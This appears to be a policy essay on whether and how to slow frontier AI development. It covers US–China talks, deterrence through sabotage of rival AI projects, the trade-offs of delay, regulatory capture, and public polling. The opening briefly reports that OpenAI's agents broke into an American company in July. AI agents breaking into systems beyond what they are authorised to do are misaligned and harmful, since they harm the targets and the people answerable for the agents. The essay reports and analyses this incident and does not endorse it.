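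These are small steps, but the incident channel could be very useful. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken it for an attack by the US government. An early call from Washington could have prevented that dangerous misunderstanding. Shared testing methods would also help the two countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

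In terms of the game, the talks might raise p, the trust each country has in the other, but they have not raised q so far, because neither government has agreed to let the other inspect anything.

### Opponents and supporters of a deal

Trump objects to slowing AI development on the grounds that the United States would lose its lead. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails for that reason, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mills (*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026) reports that he wanted to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and called the Department of Justice the main guardrail. In Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

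Bessent says that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also thinks the American lead makes negotiation possible. In May he said he did not think the two countries would be "having the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us".

The second of these claims can support the opposite policy. If the United States can bargain well because it is ahead, it should seek an agreement before China catches up, since it will have less to offer later. Bessent might object that an agreement would give away the lead that made it possible, but this applies mainly to a shared ceiling or to slowing alone, because a mutual speed limit would preserve the lead. His point about cyberattacks is harder to answer, because defenders benefit from strong models. A slowdown would have to let them keep using and adapting existing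 models.

An agreement has supporters in both countries, but they have less power. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for international coordination on AI safety. Axios reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier", warned that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Prominent Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, joined Hinton and Bengio in a 2024 statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. A 2026 article from Fudan University in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation between the two countries promising.

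These statements show that informed people in both countries take the danger seriously, but not that either government is ready to act. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

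### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation collects signatures for Team Human, had proposed a different way to restrain the race. He set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would stop developing AI immediately or once it showed dangerous abilities. They argue that armies want those abilities, such as hacking, so neither side would believe the other had stopped. They say a treaty would not help without verification, because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on, and that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They also reject both leaving developers unrestricted and launching an American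 "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first, which they expect China would try to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. Sabotage could begin with spying and escalate to secretly corrupting a training run, openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power, and finally missile strikes. They think the great powers are already in this situation, because large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

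Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability m and leaves the racer with nothing. With the original payoffs, racing alone then has an expected payoff of 4 × (1 − m), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once m exceeds 1/4. A country that expects sabotage therefore has a reason not to race, even without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the resulting stalemate might postpone superintelligence.

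One difficulty is that rivals have to detect a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. If progress came mainly from better methods run on chips a company already owned, spies might notice too late. States would also have to agree on which projects justify sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues list setting such thresholds among the open-ended problems with no purely technical solution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides but doubts that it could stop AI progress permanently. It also warns that deterrence risks military escalation. If companies made their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

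The paper and the campaign conflict less than they seem to. Team Human asks for an agreement with a watchdog and tracked chips, while Hendrycks and colleagues object to voluntary promises and unverifiable treaties. They also support tracking chips, and say that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was creating dangerous new models.

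The two still differ on how states should behave. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to compete by making their own chips and adopting AI weapons, restrained by fear of attack. Hendrycks also thought treaties would fail unless states could threaten force. Team Human wants the same countries to slow frontier AI together, and presents this as a problem they can solve as they have solved others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty comes closer to combining the two positions, because it permits attacks on data centres as a last resort.

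### States outside an agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out almost 200 other countries. Most of them could not train a frontier model today. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have to take part from the start, because the two governments could not control the supply of chips without them.

An outside country could catch up if the members of an agreement froze their models at today's level. If its largest possible training run were one-twentieth the size of the biggest so far, it would have to make training twenty times as efficient to match them.

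- If its chip supply doubles each year and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, it improves sixfold a year and catches up in about 20 months.
- If members cut off its supply of new chips, it improves threefold a year and catches up in about two years and nine months.
- If it also has to manage with half the usual rate of improvement in methods, because researchers in member countries have stopped publishing theirs, it needs about five and a half years.

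An embargo on chips alone would therefore delay the outsider by only about a year. Restricting research would delay it further, but would do much more harm to science. Members that kept improving slowly would be harder to catch up with than members that stopped, which is another advantage of a speed limit over a freeze.

Companies might also move to countries with no limits, as some firms move to avoid tax. A developer can relocate its staff in a few months, but it needs a large data centre to train a frontier model, so the embargo would make most destinations useless. The American rules of November 2026 already restrict what Chinese customers can rent in other countries' data centres. If the United States and China worked together, they could enforce a similar rule far more widely, using American alliances and China's 28 AI partnerships to recruit other governments.

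Some governments would still refuse to join an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers share an interest in keeping advanced chips from terrorists and small pariah states, as they do with nuclear material. North Korea would be a hard case because it is already under sanctions and could buy smuggled chips with some of the billions it has stolen through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Its small stock of chips would at least limit the AI systems it could train.

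A large nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia would be more dangerous than North Korea, because it could buy or build far more computing power and members could not attack its data centres without risking nuclear war. The United States and China would do better to bring Russia into an agreement while it is still well behind and has more to gain from access to their models than from trying to build its own.

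## The objection from lost benefits and other costs

A slowdown could harm people even if every rival kept to it. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some patients would die waiting for it. Company leaders who called for slower development in September have also promised very large benefits from AI. *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), by the research group MIT FutureTech, reports that Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The group agrees that AI is transforming science but calls itself "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of such claims.

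### What AI already does for science

Hurricane forecasting is one of the clearest current benefits of AI. AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people on the coast about an extra day of useful warning.

Drug research may benefit too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, describes how the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins using reasoning and computer code. A protein that binds to the right target in the body can form the basis of a drug. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), laboratory tests of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found that 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. In a second experiment, the models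 redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. These are early results, since a protein that binds in a laboratory may still be useless or harmful in a patient.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of this time on more research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to check AI's output. As AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking. These are the scientists' own estimates, and saving time does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

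Other surveys are similarly positive but harder to interpret. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, reports that 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study covered scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, who are unlikely to be sceptical of AI. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages.

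The time needed for testing limits how much AI can speed up drug development. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 8.2. Another tenfold improvement saves only about two more months. A stronger model could save much more time if it picked better candidates, so that fewer trials failed, or if it found ways to shorten the trials.

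### Which benefits need stronger models

Supporters of a slowdown reply that people could keep using the AI they already have. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which is much stricter than a slowdown, would leave existing models in use.

This reply works well for weather forecasts and most routine research. DeepMind's hurricane model is specialised, so its developers could keep improving it under rules that covered only frontier AI. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and found that scientists use these for predictions in their own fields and general models for coding, analysis and writing. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. Its main finding, as summarised in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use AI most for work it already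 does well and less for the problems they consider hardest.

Older models can also produce valuable ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Having that list at the start could have saved them years, although they would still have needed experiments to find out which explanation was right.

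The protein results give some support to both sides. GPT-6.2's success rate was 10.9 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, though the comparison is rough because the rates come from different experiments. OpenAI also still needed specialised models to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. But on a computer benchmark, 43.7 per cent of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. If laboratory tests confirm this, a slowdown that delayed the newest general models would also delay some drug research.

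Mathematics depends more clearly on stronger general models, since according to Pachocki, groundbreaking results began only with models much better than GPT-4. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes biology's slower progress to its dependence on work in real laboratories. Codreanu told an interviewer in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at" still limit discovery. More capable AI might remove that limit, but so might more laboratories and technicians, which a slowdown would not forbid.

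The reply therefore applies to much of what AI does now but to very little of what its developers promise. A cure for ageing, if one is possible, will probably require either much better AI or a very long wait. The case against delay depends mainly on such benefits, which nobody can yet measure.

### A worked trade-off

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. If the delay also reduces the risk that AI kills everyone, it saves lives on average, and the two effects balance when:

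reduction in risk = lives lost to delay ÷ world population

6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points

On these figures, a year's delay that lowered the risk from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent would be worthwhile, because it would save 8.2 million lives on average and lose 6 million. The delay would not be worthwhile if it lowered the risk only to 4.95 per cent. The figures are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

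| Assumption changed | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| AI would prevent 1 per cent of deaths | 0.007 |
| AI would prevent half of deaths | 0.37 |
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.73 |
| Each patient saved gains 10 years of life, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.02 |
| Future generations count fully (Bostrom's 2003 estimate, explained below) | 0.0000001 |

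A delay cannot remove more risk than exists, so if the total risk is one in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent, a year's delay is not worth 6 million lives. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary should oppose any delay. If the risk is 10 per cent, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough to justify the year's delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone with that view needs only modest confidence that safety researchers would use the time well in order to support a delay.

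The calculation leaves out many benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and less illness, and including them would increase the estimated harm from delay. It also assumes that delaying AI by a year would delay cures by a year, but the delay to cures may be shorter if laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test.

### Bostrom on future people and living ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two different answers to this question. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered everyone who could one day live around other stars. If each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling those stars would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

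Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the potential, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

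That argument depends on counting people who may never exist, which many people refuse to do. On a person-affecting view, the people who matter are those alive now and those who will exist anyway. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that living people die of old age before the technology arrives.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, an immediate launch increases average life expectancy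 when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, whereas a slowdown would delay the launch. The calculation also uses an average, so it gives the same result whether AI has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill 97 per cent of people. Hardly anyone would accept the second outcome so that the survivors could live for centuries.

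Bostrom's next model is more relevant, because it lets people wait while safety improves. The best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk at the start, m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. It produces these delays:

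| Risk at the start | Safety work removes 1% of the risk each year | 10% each year | 50% each year | 90% each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When safety work is very slow, waiting achieves little, so going ahead is usually best in the model. When safety work is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense when the risk is high and safety work makes steady, moderate progress.

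However, the model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, while the real rate is about 0.75 per cent because most people are not old. If the formula uses the real rate, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent annual progress rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But on Bostrom's other assumptions, the best delay must lie between the two, and it could easily be several years.

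In Bostrom's refinements, giving less weight to distant years favours waiting, as does aversion to gambling with one's life, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence favours speed. He also argues that safety researchers will learn fastest once they can study the finished system, in the first weeks or months and then for about another year. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build such a system and then pausing briefly before using it widely.

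To follow this advice, people have to recognise when they have reached the point to pause and be able to stop there. Bostrom concedes that a leading company can pause alone only for as long as its lead lasts, which at present is a few months. The most productive pause would come just when competitors had the most to gain by continuing. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors. They could do that at short notice only if they had already worked out how to inspect each other, so even Bostrom's fast route is a reason to prepare an agreement now.

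Critics object to Bostrom's whole approach. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration that he thinks Bostrom favours "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader expected people to quote the calculation as support for going faster, although it assumes away most moral and practical problems. Bostrom apparently replied that the person-affecting view was not the one he would endorse all things considered. In the preface to the paper's online version, he writes that he set aside an analysis focused on reducing extinction risk and might never write it. The paper is therefore good evidence that delay has a serious downside for living people, but it doesn't show that governments should reject a slowdown.

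Delay also exposes future generations to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these against the risk from AI. Waiting another year makes sense if the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the chance that other dangers will destroy civilisation that year. For example, waiting is clearly better if a year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch from 90 to 91 per cent and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. It is no longer clearly better once safety work is making very little progress. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

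### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers a scenario in which AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. He stresses that the risk figure is made up.

His result depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In Jones's model, society should use the AI as long as growth divided by annual risk exceeds this multiple. With 10 per cent growth and 1 per cent risk, the ratio is 10, so society should start. As people get richer they have more to lose, so the multiple rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5, which is already below six,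 so society should never start.

How long people should keep using the AI depends on a parameter called risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent risk. Economists commonly use both values, so standard assumptions can justify either taking a large risk of extinction or stopping early.

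In a second model, people take the whole risk of extinction at once, when they adopt AI. The table shows the largest risk they should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rate halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies very little danger, because extra consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer lives would justify far more danger, so the economic case for developing AI quickly depends mostly on cures that today's AI has not yet produced.

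In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at a risk aversion of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because so many future people would live longer. This seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument that people give up very little by waiting, because Jones assumes that they either adopt AI now or do without it forever, while Bostrom assumes that they can still build it later. A slowdown resembles Bostrom's case, provided that it eventually ends.

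Jones notes that it might be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk, a possibility his model leaves out. He also accepts that many people consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although his model treats the two alike. Tom Houlden examines pauses directly in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

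Both Bostrom and Jones point out that delay would harm some people more than others. An 80-year-old with heart disease may not live to see a treatment that arrives in 15 years, while a healthy teenager can wait for it and has more years to lose in a catastrophe. Poorer people have more to gain from rapid growth. On Bostrom's analysis, a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should prefer a shorter delay. It could also help those people directly during a slowdown by paying for more clinical trials and getting existing medicines to people who lack them.

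### The money already committed

The AI industry's plans assume rapid progress. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. If a slowdown made investors expect much lower profits, share prices could fall, lenders could lose money and builders could lose their jobs. Bostrom adds that a recession might make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, which would make international cooperation harder.

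A slowdown would put the $3 trillion at risk but would not destroy all of it. Companies could still use the data centres to run existing models for paying customers. Their models and chips would also become obsolete more slowly, so each could earn money for longer. A freeze on new chips would do much more damage than a speed limit on new models, especially to companies that had borrowed to build. Governments could reduce the shock by announcing limits well before companies signed the next round of contracts.

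In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its annual output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he considered, Jones found that spending at least 1 per cent of national output a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

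At the same $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A slowdown that destroyed the full $3 trillion would still be worthwhile if it reduced their risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points. This comparison is rough, because it ignores the wider harm of a financial crisis and because the $10 million figure is meant for small, ordinary risks. It still suggests that the potential financial loss is a reason to design a slowdown carefully, and that this loss could outweigh the lives at stake only if the risk from AI were very small or a slowdown did little to reduce it.

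### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The accusation is that a leading company wants rules it can afford and its smaller competitors can't. If risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 50%. A speed limit could also protect the leader by making it harder for others to catch up quickly.

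Sacks has his own interests in this dispute, but the problem is real regardless of either man's motives. Even an honest company can benefit from a rule that keeps out competitors, and inspectors who depend on a few large firms for expertise may come to share those firms' views. But the accusation does not show that the danger is invented. A drug company may profit from strict safety tests that its smaller rivals can't afford, and patients may still need those tests.

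Which companies bear the costs depends on the details of the rules. Governments could apply them only above a high compute threshold, so small firms building on existing models would have no new duties. They could pay for inspectors with a fee that rises with the amount of computing used. Some proposals would also hurt the leading companies most. A shared ceiling on capability would make the company in front stop advancing while the others caught up, and Lifland's pause would stop the leaders' research altogether. Legislators have good reason to seek an explanation from any leading company that supports waiting periods but opposes any ceiling.

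Team Human's demand is less open to this criticism than Amodei's plan, because it comes from a nonprofit and a group of video creators. But they leave the details to governments, and companies will try to influence those details.

### Surveillance of computing

The draft treaty would put inspectors in data centres that also handle private messages, medical records and business plans, so a system built to find forbidden training runs could become a way to spy on ordinary users.

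Most of the proposed checks, such as counting chips and measuring electricity, would not require anyone to read this material. The main exception is checking whether permitted models are doing forbidden AI research, because inspectors would have to read what the models wrote. Scher and colleagues hope to develop tamper-resistant controls in the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

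The loss of privacy would therefore depend on how strict an agreement was and how long it lasted. An agreement that slowed only the largest training runs might affect a few dozen buildings, while a ban lasting decades could eventually require checks on ordinary people's computers. Anyone who proposes such a ban should say how much privacy they would give up to enforce it.

### Power for whoever enforces the limit

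An authority that decides who may build advanced AI has a great deal of power. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would at first hold this authority, with powers ranging from approving training runs to attacking data centres. A government could also stop a critic's work by labelling it dangerous AI research.

Bostrom describes several related dangers. A strong apparatus for enforcing a pause might push the world towards totalitarianism. If armies were exempt, AI development might move into military projects, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI to seize power. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Officials could reasonably decide each year to wait one more year, until nobody remembered that the pause was meant to end. The world would then lose everything that superintelligence could have offered, instead of receiving it later.

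Supporters of an agreement can answer that continuing the race also concentrates power. A single company or government that built a superintelligence it could control might have more power than any inspectorate. Scher and colleagues think the race carries more authoritarian risk than their agreement would, but they give no figures. Even if they are right, that does not justify a badly designed inspectorate.

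Governments could limit an enforcer's power by making armies follow the same rules as companies, letting developers appeal to independent judges, and separating the people who inspect from those who punish. They could also make the limits on AI development expire after, say, five years unless every major party voted to renew them. This would make an accidental permanent ban much less likely, but it would also let any one of those parties end the agreement by refusing to vote, perhaps when the others thought the danger was greatest. If renewal needed only a majority, no single country could end the limits, but the United States or China might have to obey rules it had voted against.

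## Public pressure and the response of governments

Team Human's organisers expect governments to act once they see how much the public cares. This can work only if the public wants a slowdown and governments respond to what the public wants. In the United States, most people say that AI is developing too fast, though few treat AI as their most important issue. The American government has so far responded with voluntary commitments and draft laws.

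### What Americans tell pollsters

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four per cent thought it was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Other polls have produced lower figures. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57 per cent among 6,594 people on online panels. But Blue Rose let people answer "not sure", and 15 per cent did. Among those who gave an opinion, the share choosing "too fast" was:

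57 ÷ (100 − 15) = 67 per cent

That is slightly higher than the AP-NORC figure from six months later. The two samples differ, so the comparison could miss a small change, but there is little sign that September's resignation and warnings changed many minds about the pace of AI, which most Americans with an opinion already thought was too fast.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Only about half want it to prioritize promoting innovation, and slightly fewer want it to prioritize competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown. Two-thirds disapprove of his handling of AI.

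Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found that in each one, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. It also cited a September Quinnipiac University poll in which a combined 73 per cent were either somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

### The 68 per cent figure

Team Human cites a September 2026 poll by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, in which 68 per cent of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) presents this figure as support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

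The figure covers two policies at once, so it doesn't show how many people would support either one alone. Someone who cares only about superintelligence might accept a pause as part of the package. The figure also concerns an American bill, while the campaign's statement calls for international agreements. An agreement might be more popular because China would slow down too, or less popular because foreign inspectors would visit American data centres.

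*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Together with the AP-NORC poll, this makes it likely that most Americans would favour some kind of slowdown, but it doesn't establish that 68 per cent would favour the one Team Human wants.

### How wording and sponsors affect the answers

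*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favored careful development to manage risks, and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The headline refers to going slow, but the option most voters chose was careful development, and many people who want care would not accept a delay. The question also had no option for voters who thought the United States could be careful and still stay ahead.

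Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* shows that slowing data centre construction is much less popular than placing conditions on it. The pollsters tested two replies to the argument that Americans should build more data centres for jobs, growth and competition with China. The first reply, which called for protecting consumers and the environment during construction and making technology companies pay their share, had a net score (support minus opposition) of +44. The second, which called for slowing or stopping construction, scored +4. If nobody was undecided, 72 per cent supported the first reply and 52 per cent the second.

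The second reply also included an attack on "tech billionaires", so the demand to slow down may not explain the whole gap. But if the same pattern holds for AI models, Team Human would find it easier to persuade people to support safety rules than a slowdown.

A 20-point difference in support is much larger than the random error in a typical poll. For a result p from a random sample of n people, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

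1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 people, and 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 65 per cent in February and March. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the apparent rise could be chance.

Poll sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that 55 per cent of voters in competitive Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19 per cent were more excited about its potential. An official of the allied AI Policy Network concluded that "we need AI legislation now". Those two figures measure only how voters feel about AI, and a worried voter may still not trust Congress to write the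 law. The general finding of public concern is probably sound, though, because AP-NORC, Fox News and Annenberg have no obvious stake in a slowdown and all found widespread caution.

### Opinion outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, but the campaign wants a global agreement. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. Public worry is greatest in the regions where the campaign plans to deliver its signatures. Similar pressure would be harder to build across Asia, and China's leaders do not face competitive elections.

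### Support and priority

A voter can support a slowdown and still vote entirely on other issues. In July 2026, Emerson College Polling asked 1,100 likely voters for their top issue (*Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026). Threats to democracy came first with 28 per cent, followed by the economy (27), immigration (16) and healthcare (13). That left 16 per cent for everything else, including AI. The poll preceded the September warnings, which may have made AI more important to voters.

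In *Proceed with Caution*, Whittaker (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a centre-left think tank, and found that they worried most about technology's immediate risks to themselves and their families. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Politicians focus most on voters who might change their vote. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 68 per cent support a slowdown and 32 per cent oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 5 per cent of the opponents would vote on this issue alone, a candidate who backs a slowdown gains 1,360 votes and loses 1,600, a net loss of 240 even though most voters agree with the candidate.

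If the share of committed supporters rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the gain becomes 2,040 votes, and the position wins more votes than it loses. The campaign could therefore change a politician's calculation by getting one more supporter in a hundred to care enough to change their vote, without converting any opponents. This is the best argument for Team Human's approach, although signing an online petition takes so little effort that a legislator can't tell which signers would do so.

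### The November 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Republicans lost at least seven seats in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House.

AI's part in this is uncertain. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite a poll in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters said the same of other issues, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The 56 per cent figure is much higher than Emerson's results would suggest, partly because voters could name several major factors in this poll but only one top issue in Emerson's. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that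 AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

Local ballot measures on data centres gave the clearest result. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts 41 such measures across 10 states, 40 of which went against the industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape important races. Data centres affect electricity bills, water and the view from people's homes, so they give people a reason to vote that an abstract risk may not.

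The AI industry also did badly in races where it spent money. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Two groups on the other side, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

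That record is easy to overinterpret. The groups favouring regulation outspent the industry by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, by Gage's count, so this was not a victory of ordinary voters over big money. The Democratic wave might also have produced many of the same results without these groups. If each of the 11 targets had a 90 per cent chance of losing anyway, all 11 would have lost about 31 per cent of the time.

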